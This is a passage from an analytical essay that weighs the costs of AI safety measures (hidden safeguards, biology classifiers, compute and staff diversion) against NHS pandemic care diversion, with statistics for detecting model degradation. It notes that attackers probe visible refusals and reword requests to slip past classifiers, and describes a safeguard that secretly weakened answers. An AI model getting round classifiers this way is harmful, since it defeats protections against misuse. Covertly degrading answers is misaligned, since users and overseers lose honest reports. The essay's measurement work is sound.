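In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Willison quotes Anthropic's technical reason for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time to build. A hidden one can target a narrower set of requests and catch very few harmless ones. This is plausible, because an attacker can learn a little from each visible refusal about what is blocked, and a company can compensate by blocking a wider range of requests.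 When Anthropic announced the reversal, it warned that users might see more false positives.

So visibility may increase the number of harmless users who get a worse answer. But users who can see the restriction can reword the request, use another model or complain, while a user who receives a secretly weakened answer may spend days building on it. Nobody outside the company can check its claim of very few false positives, because the people affected don't know to report them. Even a user who suspected a problem could not tell whether the model had lost an ability in training (interference), was short of computing power (diversion) or had been deliberately limited (restriction).

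Ordinary testing would not have found the safeguard. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of requests and a hidden safeguard makes it fail on a random 0.03% of them. Overall success falls to 79.976%, and a tester would need about 44 million requests before the change and another 44 million after it to detect the fall reliably. If the tester knew which kind of request to send, and the safeguard cut success on that kind from 80% to 50%, about 40 requests before and 40 after would be enough.

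### How many prompts a test needs

These numbers come from a standard formula. Suppose that a tester sends one set of prompts to the old version of a model and a different set to the new version, and that the true success rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$. The number of independent prompts needed for each version is about

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so a test of two equally good versions would wrongly report a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test would detect a real drop of the assumed size four times out of five.

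The formula gives about 25,600 prompts per version for a fall from 80% to 79%, and about 2,900 for a fall to 77%. The gap is squared in the denominator, so a loss one third the size takes roughly nine times as many prompts to detect.

Few tests are that big. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that MarginLab, an independent group, set up a test of Claude Code in response to the 2025 bugs. If such a tracker runs 50 tasks a day and the model succeeds on about half, one day's score has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The margin shrinks to 5.2 points over a week (350 tasks) and 2.6 points over four weeks (1,400 tasks). The harmful prompt line was in use for four days, or about 200 tasks, so a tracker of this size would have had little chance of detecting a 3-point drop.

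A tester can save most of this effort by giving both versions the same prompts. Some prompts are much harder than others, so with separate sets, one version may get more of the hard ones by chance. With a shared set, both versions face the same hard prompts, and only the prompts where their results differ help show which is better.

Suppose the old and new versions answer the same 10,000 questions, and the old one gets 8,000 right and the new one 7,900. If an analyst treats these results as separate samples, the gap of 1 percentage point has a standard error of 0.57 points and is not statistically significant. But comparing the results question by question might show that 550 answers went from right to wrong and 450 from wrong to right. If the versions were equally good, those 1,000 changes should split about evenly, and chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 500 tries,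 so the paired results are strong evidence of a loss.

A paired test, in which both versions answer every prompt, needs about $7.84f/d^2$ prompts to detect a drop of $d$ in the success rate, where $f$ is the share of prompts whose result changes. Detecting a 1-point drop takes about 7,800 prompts if 10% of results change and about 2,350 if 3% do.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used this method in *When LLMs get significantly worse* to check whether cheaper ways of running a model make it perform worse. On about 25,000 questions, one of these lowered a small Llama model's score by 0.79 points. A rule of thumb that ignores drops below 2 points would have missed this, but the paired test left almost no doubt that it was real. They also flagged a 0.29-point drop in a larger model. That result is less certain because they ran three versions of the test and counted a drop if any of them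 was significant, which raises the risk of a false alarm above 5%.

Some answers change even when the model does not, so counting changed answers is not enough to measure lost performance. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with the same settings, 1.3% of its answers changed. Up to 2.8% changed when they moved it to different hardware or software. Rounding errors cause these changes, which make answers better about as often as they make them worse.

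They also found a way to run the tests with less computation. In a set of 12,032 questions, the answers to 5,604 never changed between right and wrong over ten slightly randomised runs. Dropping those questions nearly halved the test and kept at least 85% of the changes that mattered.

Outsiders can't test the old version after a company replaces it, so they can run a paired test only if they have already saved the old version's result on each question, not just its average score.

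Even a paired test can mislead if the prompts are not independent. Ten questions about one document provide less information than ten questions about ten documents, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas that account for this. The problem seems common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical test procedures report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If a model's answers vary between attempts, testers can also average several answers to each question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that combining pairing with averaging can reveal differences several times smaller than testers could otherwise detect.

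### An AI counterpart to the NHS method

A fixed set of prompts can only reveal losses on the tasks someone thought to include. The study of NHS deaths avoided this problem by predicting the outcome for every patient and comparing hospitals' prediction errors with their Covid-19 load. An AI company could do something similar with the requests it receives.

It would first need to use data collected before a safeguard changed to predict how likely the model was to succeed on each request. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is feasible for exam-style questions. The researchers had a language model rate 16,108 questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of social science each demands. They added a rating of how hard the answer is to guess, then trained a simple statistical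 model to predict which questions each of 15 language models would get right.

Given one question that a model got right and one it got wrong, the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 75% on benchmarks it had not seen in training. Its predicted success rates were off by about 1 percentage point on familiar material and 4 points on the new benchmarks.

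An error of 4 points is larger than many of the losses worth looking for, so a gap between predicted and observed success would not prove much on its own. The company would need to follow how the gap changes. Let $G_{k,t}$ be observed minus predicted success for task type $k$ in week $t$, and let $L_{k,t}$ be the safeguard load, such as the share of those requests that a classifier flags. Then it could estimate

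$$G_{k,t} = \alpha_k + \nu_t + \beta L_{k,t} + \varepsilon_{k,t}.$$

The terms work as in the NHS regression, with task types in place of trusts and weeks in place of months. The term $\nu_t$ captures anything that affects all task types equally in a given week, such as a server fault. The coefficient $\beta$ is the change in success associated with more flagging.

The table shows an invented example for the week after a new classifier is introduced. It assumes that predictions had been accurate until then and that no requests were flagged.

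| Task type | Predicted success | Observed success | Gap in points | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting contracts | 82% | 81% | −1 | 0% |
| Fixing software faults | 75% | 72% | −3 | 10% |
| Molecular biology | 70% | 58% | −12 | 55% |

Success on contracts fell by 1 point without any flagging, so the company should look for another cause of that drop. Beyond that 1 point, success fell by 2 points for every 10 percentage points of flagging.

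This version of the design suits restrictions best. A diversion that gave every request a little less computing power would be absorbed by $\nu_t$, as the national order to postpone operations was in the NHS regressions. The company could detect such a diversion by comparing groups of servers that safety work had filled to different degrees, measuring waiting times and usage limits as well as success. Interference arrives all at once with a new model version, so the company would learn more about it by running the same prompts on copies of the model saved before and after safety training. This comparison can't fully separate the effect of safety if the same training also taught the model to be helpful.

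No outsider has all the data that the design needs.

| Data | Who has it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Requests by task type, before and after the change | The company; outside developers for their own products | People who meet refusals may leave or ask for easier things |
| Whether each answer succeeded | Often nobody; users for some tasks | User ratings are selective, and AI graders make mistakes |
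| Flags, switches and refusals | The company; developers for their own requests | A hidden safeguard leaves outsiders no record |
| Dates of other changes to prompts, settings and software | The company | Changes that overlap are hard to separate |
| Waiting times, usage limits and spare processors | Users for the first two; the company for all three | Demand may rise at the same time |

The second row shows the biggest obstacle. A hospital knows whether a patient died, but an AI company rarely learns whether a contract held up or an experiment worked. Programming is easier to check because the company can sometimes run the code. Grading real requests also raises a privacy problem, because a person or another model has to read them.

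In August 2026, Anthropic improved both the biology classifier and the substitute model used with Fable 5. If biologists got better answers that month, the regression could not have separated the effects of the two changes.

A more direct test would avoid some of these problems. The company could take a random sample of flagged requests, have both the stronger model and the substitute answer each one, show the user only the substitute's answer, and grade both. Because both models answer the same real requests, it doesn't matter whether flagged requests are harder than others. The test needs extra computing power, and for the riskiest requests the company would have to keep the unseen answers very secure or leave those requests out.

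Whichever method the company uses, it should first measure the gap that appears when nothing has changed, and test whether the method detects damage the company has caused on purpose. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes both kinds of check. It also recommends deciding in advance how small a difference counts as none. Without such a limit, a company can run a small test, find no significant drop and announce that there is no loss. With 500 separate prompts per version and a success rate near 80%, a measured change of zero is still compatible with a true loss of almost 5 percentage points.

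### What companies and trackers publish now

System cards are the fullest public record of lost performance. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports how often the model refuses harmless requests in several areas, and gives some scores with the safeguards on and off. According to its summary, Fable 5 performs much like Mythos 5 where the classifiers don't trigger and much like Opus 4.8 where they do. This is useful to a customer who knows how often the classifiers will trigger on her own work, but she can't learn that from the card.

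A card can also leave out the worst-affected tasks. The card has no ProgramBench score for Fable 5 because the test triggers the cybersecurity classifiers, according to Digital Applied (2026). A reader who averaged only the tests with both scores would therefore underestimate the loss.

Cards also go out of date. Anthropic's changelog records that it replaced the description of the hidden safeguard on 11 June, so the original wording survives mainly in copies and quotations. Fable 5's classifiers changed again in July and August. Vals AI publishes one score with fallback and one that counts fallback as failure, which is more informative, and a tester can repeat the measurement after each change.

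Few published model comparisons give a margin of error. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for calculating one, reanalysed a public ranking of several models and found that a third of the differences between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

Status pages mostly report errors rather than lost quality. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) records a fault on 31 March that lasted less than an hour. The bug that erased Claude Code's reasoning was active that day and for another ten days, but it produced poor answers instead of error messages. A status page can report lost quality, as the 2025 notice about Sonnet 4 did, but that notice appeared only after the bug it described had been fixed.

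Outside trackers can at least detect that something has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap method that asks a model for a single token and records the probabilities it assigns to the possible choices. The researchers checked 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked about some earlier changes, two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they could not share details. The researchers conclude that undisclosed changes are pervasive whether or not a model is open, but 34 of the 37 involved models that anyone can download, so there is little evidence about closed models. The method also can't show whether a change made the answers worse. That requires a graded test of the affected task.

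## Where the hospital comparison holds and where it fails

Losing routine care in 2020 harmed patients without Covid-19 so much partly because the NHS could not quickly train more nurses, and partly because many illnesses get worse while the patient waits. Not all of this applies to AI services, so safety work may cause their users smaller or different losses.

### Staff, chips and release dates

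The comparison works best for specialist staff. When Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work, it could not replace them within weeks, just as a hospital could not replace its anaesthetists that quickly. New engineers have to learn the company's systems, often from the colleagues who have just moved. The move probably delayed new features and fixes, by an amount that depends on how much spare capacity the teams had.

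The supply of chips is also fixed in the short run. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that AI companies often have to buy computing power before they know how much their customers will want. They have to ration it if they buy too little, and may go bankrupt if they buy far too much. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "no hedge on earth" against overbuying. This makes spare processors hard to justify for much the same reason as spare hospital beds.

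But an AI company also has a large pool of processors that don't serve customers. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Suppose the split is 30% for customers and 70% for research, and new safety work needs 5% of the total. If the company takes this from the processors serving customers, the service loses a sixth of its capacity and goes from 75% busy to 90% busy. If the company takes it from research, research loses about 7% of its compute and customers notice nothing that day, though they lose out later if the next model is late or weaker than it would have been. The NHS could postpone some work too, but the people waiting for hip replacements were already in pain.

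Developers can't easily bring a release forward by spending more money. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike describes alignment training as steps that mostly have to happen in order, and extra chips don't help people write and compare answers faster. A delay affects every customer, but each loses only the difference between the new model and the one she already has. If the new model would save a programmer 20 minutes a day, she loses five hours when it is delayed by three working weeks.

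### Rationing in 2026

Diverting compute does more harm the closer a service is to its capacity, and several services were close to theirs in 2026. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google limited Meta's use of its Gemini models because demand exceeded capacity, and that Meta told its staff to conserve tokens. The limits reportedly delayed some projects (Curry, 2026, *Google Limits Meta’s Gemini Access as AI Demand Surges*).

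Nick Patience, who writes about the AI industry, cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said that rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Some of these limits may reflect pricing more than scarcity, since an AI company can sell a small allowance even when it has spare processors.

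Outages also increased. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* cites a count by Ookla, which collects users' reports of faults. Four large AI apps had a combined 51 days of major disruption in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Software faults can cause outages, as can a shortage of capacity. The method also exaggerates the rise for a fast-growing app, because it counts any day with more than ten times the app's median number of reports, and that median includes months when the app had far fewer users.

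Other companies had chips to spare. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 81% of enterprises running AI in production said the processors they used sat idle at least half the time. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers. According to Parekh's *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026), SpaceX cut the rent on one type of Nvidia chip by more than a quarter, and Anthropic handed some chips back. But in November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply.

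These reports are compatible if the spare chips are in the wrong places. In the spring of 2020, some NHS trusts ran out of ventilator beds while neighbouring trusts had room. An AI company can fix this kind of mismatch by renting servers, which is easier than moving critically ill patients, so its shortages should end sooner. None of these sources lists safety work as a cause of the rationing, but a rationed service has little spare capacity for safety work.

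### Copies and falling costs

A surgeon can operate on only one patient at a time, but a company can run the same model on thousands of servers, and answering one user doesn't use the model up. Crowding should therefore cause waits, usage limits and outages without making the answers worse, unless the company shortens the model's reasoning to save compute. On hospital wards, crowding also seems to have made the care worse.

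An overwhelmed hospital harms only its own patients, while damage from safety training reaches every copy of the model. Repairing the model also fixes every copy. Leike notes that most of the cost of aligning a language model doesn't depend on the model's size. It shouldn't depend much on the number of users either, so the cost per user falls as the service grows.

A nursing degree in England takes three years, and intensive care nurses need further training after that. By contrast, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, according to Epoch AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that by October 2026 Anthropic had committed to about $800 billion of computing power. But these contracts don't guarantee working servers. Patience points out that up to $44.6 billion of the commitments depends on a supplier finding money it doesn't yet have. Shortages of chips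 and helium and delays at data centres also limit how fast capacity can grow, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI companies are tightening token limits*.

Each year, companies also need less money to get the same result from AI. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, cost $0.30 a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004.

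At that rate, falling costs would soon make up for the 23.7% of extra compute that Anthropic's early classifiers used. The time $t$ this takes, in years, satisfies

$$13^{\,t} = 1.237, \quad \text{so} \quad t = \frac{\ln 1.237}{\ln 13} \approx 0.083,$$

which is about a month. After that, an answer checked by the classifiers costs no more than an unchecked answer did before. The overhead is still there, because an unchecked answer would now be cheaper still, but the user is no worse off than she was a month earlier. The NHS waiting list is still far longer than it was in February 2020.

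This calculation is optimistic in several ways. Once a level of performance is two years old, its cost falls more slowly, by 32% a quarter, and the same overhead takes about 50 days to offset. Roodman and Bye suggest that prices may fall quickly at first because companies briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance. Removing that premium helps customers without freeing any processors. They also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice.

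Falling costs also help least with the newest models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running frontier models rises by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Last year's performance soon costs almost nothing, but anyone who needs the best model has to compete for scarce processors. Total spending on compute also keeps rising because use grows faster than unit costs fall, according to Axios.

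### Which losses can be undone

Medical losses can continue for years after a service recovers, because reopening a hospital's scanners can't shrink a tumour that grew while they were closed. Most AI losses should end with their cause, since a company can restore an earlier version of a model or prompt. When Anthropic removed the harmful line from Claude Code's prompt after four days, the drop in quality ended. The size of an AI loss therefore depends heavily on how quickly the company notices the problem. The bug that erased Claude Code's reasoning lasted two weeks, and fixing it did not repair any bad code that users had already put into their products.

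Most requests to an AI model can also wait. An hour's delay in treating sepsis can kill a patient, but a student who reaches a usage limit can try again an hour later and lose only that hour.

She can also try another model. Leike describes switching as particularly easy for developers who reach a model through an API, the interface that connects it to other software. He mentions that two rival image generators with fewer safeguards than DALL·E 2 were more widely adopted, though he cautions that they also differed in other ways. When Anthropic capped use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, according to Axios. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Unlike a patient in an ambulance, who has no alternative, a user who can switch loses at most the effort and expense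 of switching, plus any difference in quality between the two models.

Some users can't switch easily, though. An employer may have approved only one supplier for confidential data, and some workers have built their routines around one product, as the title of PYMNTS's *Employees Say Claude Is the AI They Can't Work Without* (2026) suggests. In *Starving Genies*, an essay in his newsletter, the software developer Kent Beck writes that work stops when a heavy user reaches a daily cap, and that caps push developers towards paying for each use, so some lose money instead of time. Even Meta, which builds its own models, reportedly had to delay projects when Google limited its access. Switching also doesn't help if the rival blocks the same requests, as might happen to a virologist.

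The most serious objection concerns AI agents that act without someone checking each step. Suppose an agent is moving a hospital's records to a new database when a classifier flags the work. A weaker model takes over, misreads what has already been done and deletes the only good copy, which trying again an hour later can't restore. This example is invented, but LatchBio's tests showed that Fable's safeguards can interrupt a task already under way.

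Such accidents might be too rare to change average scores and still account for most of the harm. AI losses will look more like medical ones as companies give agents more work of this kind. A company could reduce the risk by pausing a flagged agent at a safe point and alerting its owner, though a pause can also do damage if the agent is repairing something urgent.

### Losses without a shortage

The hospital comparison fails most clearly for safety classifiers. Fable 5 refused biologists' questions at launch because of a rule, so doubling Anthropic's processors would not have changed any of the refusals. The arithmetic of queues doesn't apply either, since the loss is the same at night as at the busiest hour. The loss depends on the share of a person's requests that the classifier flags and on how much worse the substitute is at them. If the substitute succeeds 8 percentage points less often,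 a user with 60% of her requests flagged loses 4.8 points overall, while a user with 1% flagged loses 0.08 points.

Safety training can also make a model more useful, as it did for InstructGPT, so the alignment tax can be negative. Diverting a ward to Covid-19 patients had no obvious equivalent benefit, because treating them did not make surgeons better at replacing hips.

### Counting what a safeguard prevents

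The NHS can count the Covid-19 patients it treated. That count overstates the benefit, because some would have recovered at home and others died despite treatment, but doctors know enough about the disease to estimate how many lives hospital care saved. They can then compare that number with the estimated 3,058 excess deaths among other patients. Catastrophes prevented by AI safeguards can't be counted, because they never happen. If nobody uses Fable 5 to help make a biological weapon, that may be because the classifier stopped someone or because nobody tried.

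Let $L$ be the yearly loss to harmless users in dollars, $D$ the damage a catastrophe would do, and $r$ the amount by which the safeguard lowers the yearly chance of one. The safeguard is worth having if

$$rD > L, \quad \text{or} \quad r > \frac{L}{D}.$$

If harmless users lose $500 million a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the safeguard has to lower the yearly risk by at least 0.05 percentage points, or one chance in 2,000, to be worth its cost. Suppose it cuts the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.05%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99.0% without the safeguard and 99.5% with it, so we would learn almost nothing about whether it works from ten years without a catastrophe.

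A measured loss therefore can't show by itself that a safeguard was a mistake. The NHS's decision to reserve beds in March 2020 was reasonable given what it knew, even though Covid-19 patients never needed most of them. Anthropic offers a similar defence of the broad biology block it used at launch.

A company can always assume a larger $D$, but some choices don't depend on it. If two safeguards protect equally well, the one that interferes less with harmless users is better, however bad the catastrophe would be. Anthropic's August update, which greatly reduced biology fallbacks, may be an example. The company said it had checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. But the announcement doesn't include catch rates for either version, so outsiders can't tell whether the protection stayed the same.

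The benefit also depends on whether an attacker could get the same help from a competitor's model, since attackers can switch models as easily as anyone else. Anthropic says its assessments show that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities that they could not find anywhere else. If that is right, the safeguard does the most good while the model is ahead of its rivals, but biologists also lose the most during that time because they can't find the same help elsewhere either. Both the benefit and the loss shrink once a rival offers the same abilities without a similar safeguard.

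### A vaccine, a triage rule or a quarantine

Diverting a hospital ward is a good comparison for moving engineers or processors to safety work, but other parts of medicine and public health are better comparisons for the other safety measures.

| Safety measure | Closest comparison | Who loses | What would end the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving staff or processors | A diverted ward | People who relied on their other work | More capacity, or moving them back |
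| Usage limits during a shortage | A triage rule | Customers with low priority | More capacity |
| Safety fine-tuning | A vaccine with side effects | Potentially every user, often slightly | Further training |
| A safety classifier | A quarantine | Harmless users in the flagged subjects | A more precise classifier, or proof that the user is harmless |

Healthy people take a vaccine before they are exposed to the disease, and researchers test beforehand whether the side effects are mild. Safety fine-tuning is similar because it changes the model before anyone misuses it and may slightly weaken unrelated abilities. The comparison suggests looking for small losses across many tasks before release. But a vaccine trial can also measure the benefit, because some unvaccinated participants catch the disease, whereas a trial of protection against a rare catastrophe would have almost no cases to count.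 Unlike a doctor, an AI company can also undo the treatment by restoring an earlier copy of the model.

When doctors can't treat everyone at once, they use triage to rank patients by need and likely benefit. Anthropic applied a priority rule in April 2026, when it stopped subscribers from using their plans through OpenClaw, an outside tool for running agents. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, as saying the company was "prioritizing our customers using our products and API". This rule ranked customers by how they reached the model, rather than by need or likely benefit. Triage is a poor comparison for classifiers because it assumes a shortage.

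Quarantine is a much better comparison for classifiers. Health officials confine people who may be infectious because they can't yet tell who is. If 50 of 1,000 travellers carry a disease, quarantining them all confines 950 people who don't, and a better test would free most of them. Biology classifiers have the same problem, because a request about vaccine or drug research could look like a request for help with a weapon. Anthropic notes that scientists have to grow a dangerous pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that researchers developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, from toxic components of snake venom.

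The comparison also explains why Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists could help more than extra processors would, because verification works like a negative test. The confinement is milder than a real quarantine because the user still gets an answer from a weaker fallback model.

Screening requests with a classifier is harder than testing travellers for infection, though, because people who want help with a weapon can reword their requests until they look like ordinary research. Infected travellers seldom study the test to learn how to pass it. A quarantine also usually ends after a fixed number of days, when anyone still infectious would have shown symptoms. Dangerous knowledge has no such period, so a company that wants its restrictions to be temporary has to set a date for reviewing them.
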